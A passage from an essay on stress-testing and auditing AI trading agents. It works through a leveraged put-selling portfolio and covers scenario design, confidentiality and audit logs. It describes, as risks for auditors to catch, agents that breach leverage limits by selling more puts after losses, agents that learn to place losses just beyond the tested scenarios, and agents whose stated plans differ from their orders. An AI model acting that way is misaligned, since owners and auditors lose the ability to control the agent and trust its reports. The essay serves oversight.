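| Owner's money left | $500,000 | $436,500 | $396,000 | $242,800 |
| Total exposure | $845,000 | $827,000 | $818,000 | $783,800 |
| Leverage (limit 2) | 1.69 | 1.89 | **2.07** | **3.23** |
| Loss (limit 20%) | – | 12.7% | **20.8%** | **51.4%** |

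The portfolio is within both limits today and after a 10% fall, but a 15% fall breaks both, so the account has a contingent breach. In the main account alone, without the linked account, the loss after a 15% fall would be 19%, just within the limit.

For the fourth step, suppose the agent can buy back puts on only 1,000 shares a day after the 15% fall, while the share price falls another $1 a day and each put rises by $1 a day. Closing the puts takes seven days and costs $28,000 more than the table shows, and the shares lose another $12,600. The total loss reaches 28.9%. By then, leverage is only 0.4, so an auditor who checked leverage only at the end would not see that it had exceeded the limit earlier.

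### How the agent would react

That calculation assumes the agent starts closing its puts at once. It might instead do nothing, or try to win back its losses by selling more. Suppose it sells puts on another 3,000 shares, with a strike of $85, for $5 a share. By the time the share price reaches $78, those puts are worth $10 a share.

| Response to the 15% fall | Highest leverage | Loss with the share at $78 |
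|---|---|---|
| Buys back 1,000 puts a day | 2.07 | 28.9% |
| Does nothing | 2.41 | 33.1% |
| Sells 3,000 more puts | 3.32 | 36.1% |

All three agents hold the same positions on the day of the audit, so auditors can't tell them apart from a list of holdings. An order check that blocks any increase in leverage above 2 would stop the extra sale. Auditors can therefore run the simulation with and without the order checks to find out how much the account's safety depends on them.

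An auditor can't recognise some strategies from their positions. The agent that doubles its stake after each loss may hold nothing during the audit, so the auditor has to simulate a run of losses to discover the danger. Lo's second fund, which imitated put selling with shares and cash, would also look harmless to an auditor who assumed its holdings would stay the same.

An auditor should run each crash scenario several times with small changes, and report the worst results as well as the average. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the Bank of England's Hall has raised the possibility that a tiny change in prices could abruptly change a neural network's trading signal. The auditor should also disguise the names, dates and price levels in past crashes so that the model is less likely to recognise them. Asking the agent what it would do is easier, but its answer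 may not match what it does when it has orders to place.

### What a stress test can miss

People choose the scenarios, and they tend to choose crises they remember. An auditor can reduce this bias by working backwards from the limit to the smallest shock that would breach it. For the portfolio above, a fall of about 13% would take leverage past 2. The owner then only has to judge whether such a fall could happen. But somebody still has to decide which prices can move, and whether they move together. If the two accounts held different shares, the result would depend on whether those shares fell at the same time.

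A stress test can also become a new proxy. If the owner always tests a 15% fall, an agent rewarded for passing will learn to put its losses just beyond 15%. Varying the scenarios and keeping them secret makes this harder, but repeated audits weaken the protection. Suppose an agent has a dangerous weakness that shows up in one scenario out of ten. An audit with 20 scenarios drawn at random has a 12% chance of missing it. If a developer submits ten equally dangerous versions, each facing a fresh draw, the chance that at least one passes is 73%. The owner therefore has to count failed audits as carefully as failed backtests. Detailed feedback also weakens the audit, because a developer who learns which scenarios an agent failed can train the next version to pass those scenarios and few others.

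Disclosure can harm investors whose trades rivals can copy, as they did with Long-Term Capital Management, and a fund that has to sell would not want others to know. An outside reviewer can examine the positions in confidence and report only the estimated losses under stress and any broken limits. The reviewer must be competent and independent, which is harder if the fund chooses and pays them. Confidential reviews of separate funds also can't show that many of them would have to sell the same assets at once, unless a regulator combines the results. The case against disclosure is much weaker for an account's owner, who can already see every position. The owner may still need the vendor's permission to run the agent in simulated crashes.

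Positions can also change between audits. The original put seller's options expired at each day's close, so an auditor who listed its holdings every evening would find only cash. The Basel Committee's rules partly address this problem by requiring banks to compare VaR with both their actual daily results and the results they would have had if they had kept their end-of-day positions. The second comparison would be useless for the put seller because it held only cash at the end of each day.

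A better method is to keep a continuous log of each order, each completed trade, the information given to the agent and its reply, with exact times. Somebody other than the agent's developer should keep the log, so that the developer can't edit it after a loss. The auditor can then reconstruct the account at its riskiest moment and run the stress test on it. Wang's benchmark shows that detailed logs are practical. Replaying the models' recorded answers reproduced every completed trade in all 91 runs of his main study. But a log covers only what the agent has already done, and the developer may change its model or prompt the day after an audit. The owner should therefore repeat the simulated crashes after every such change, before the new version trades with real money.
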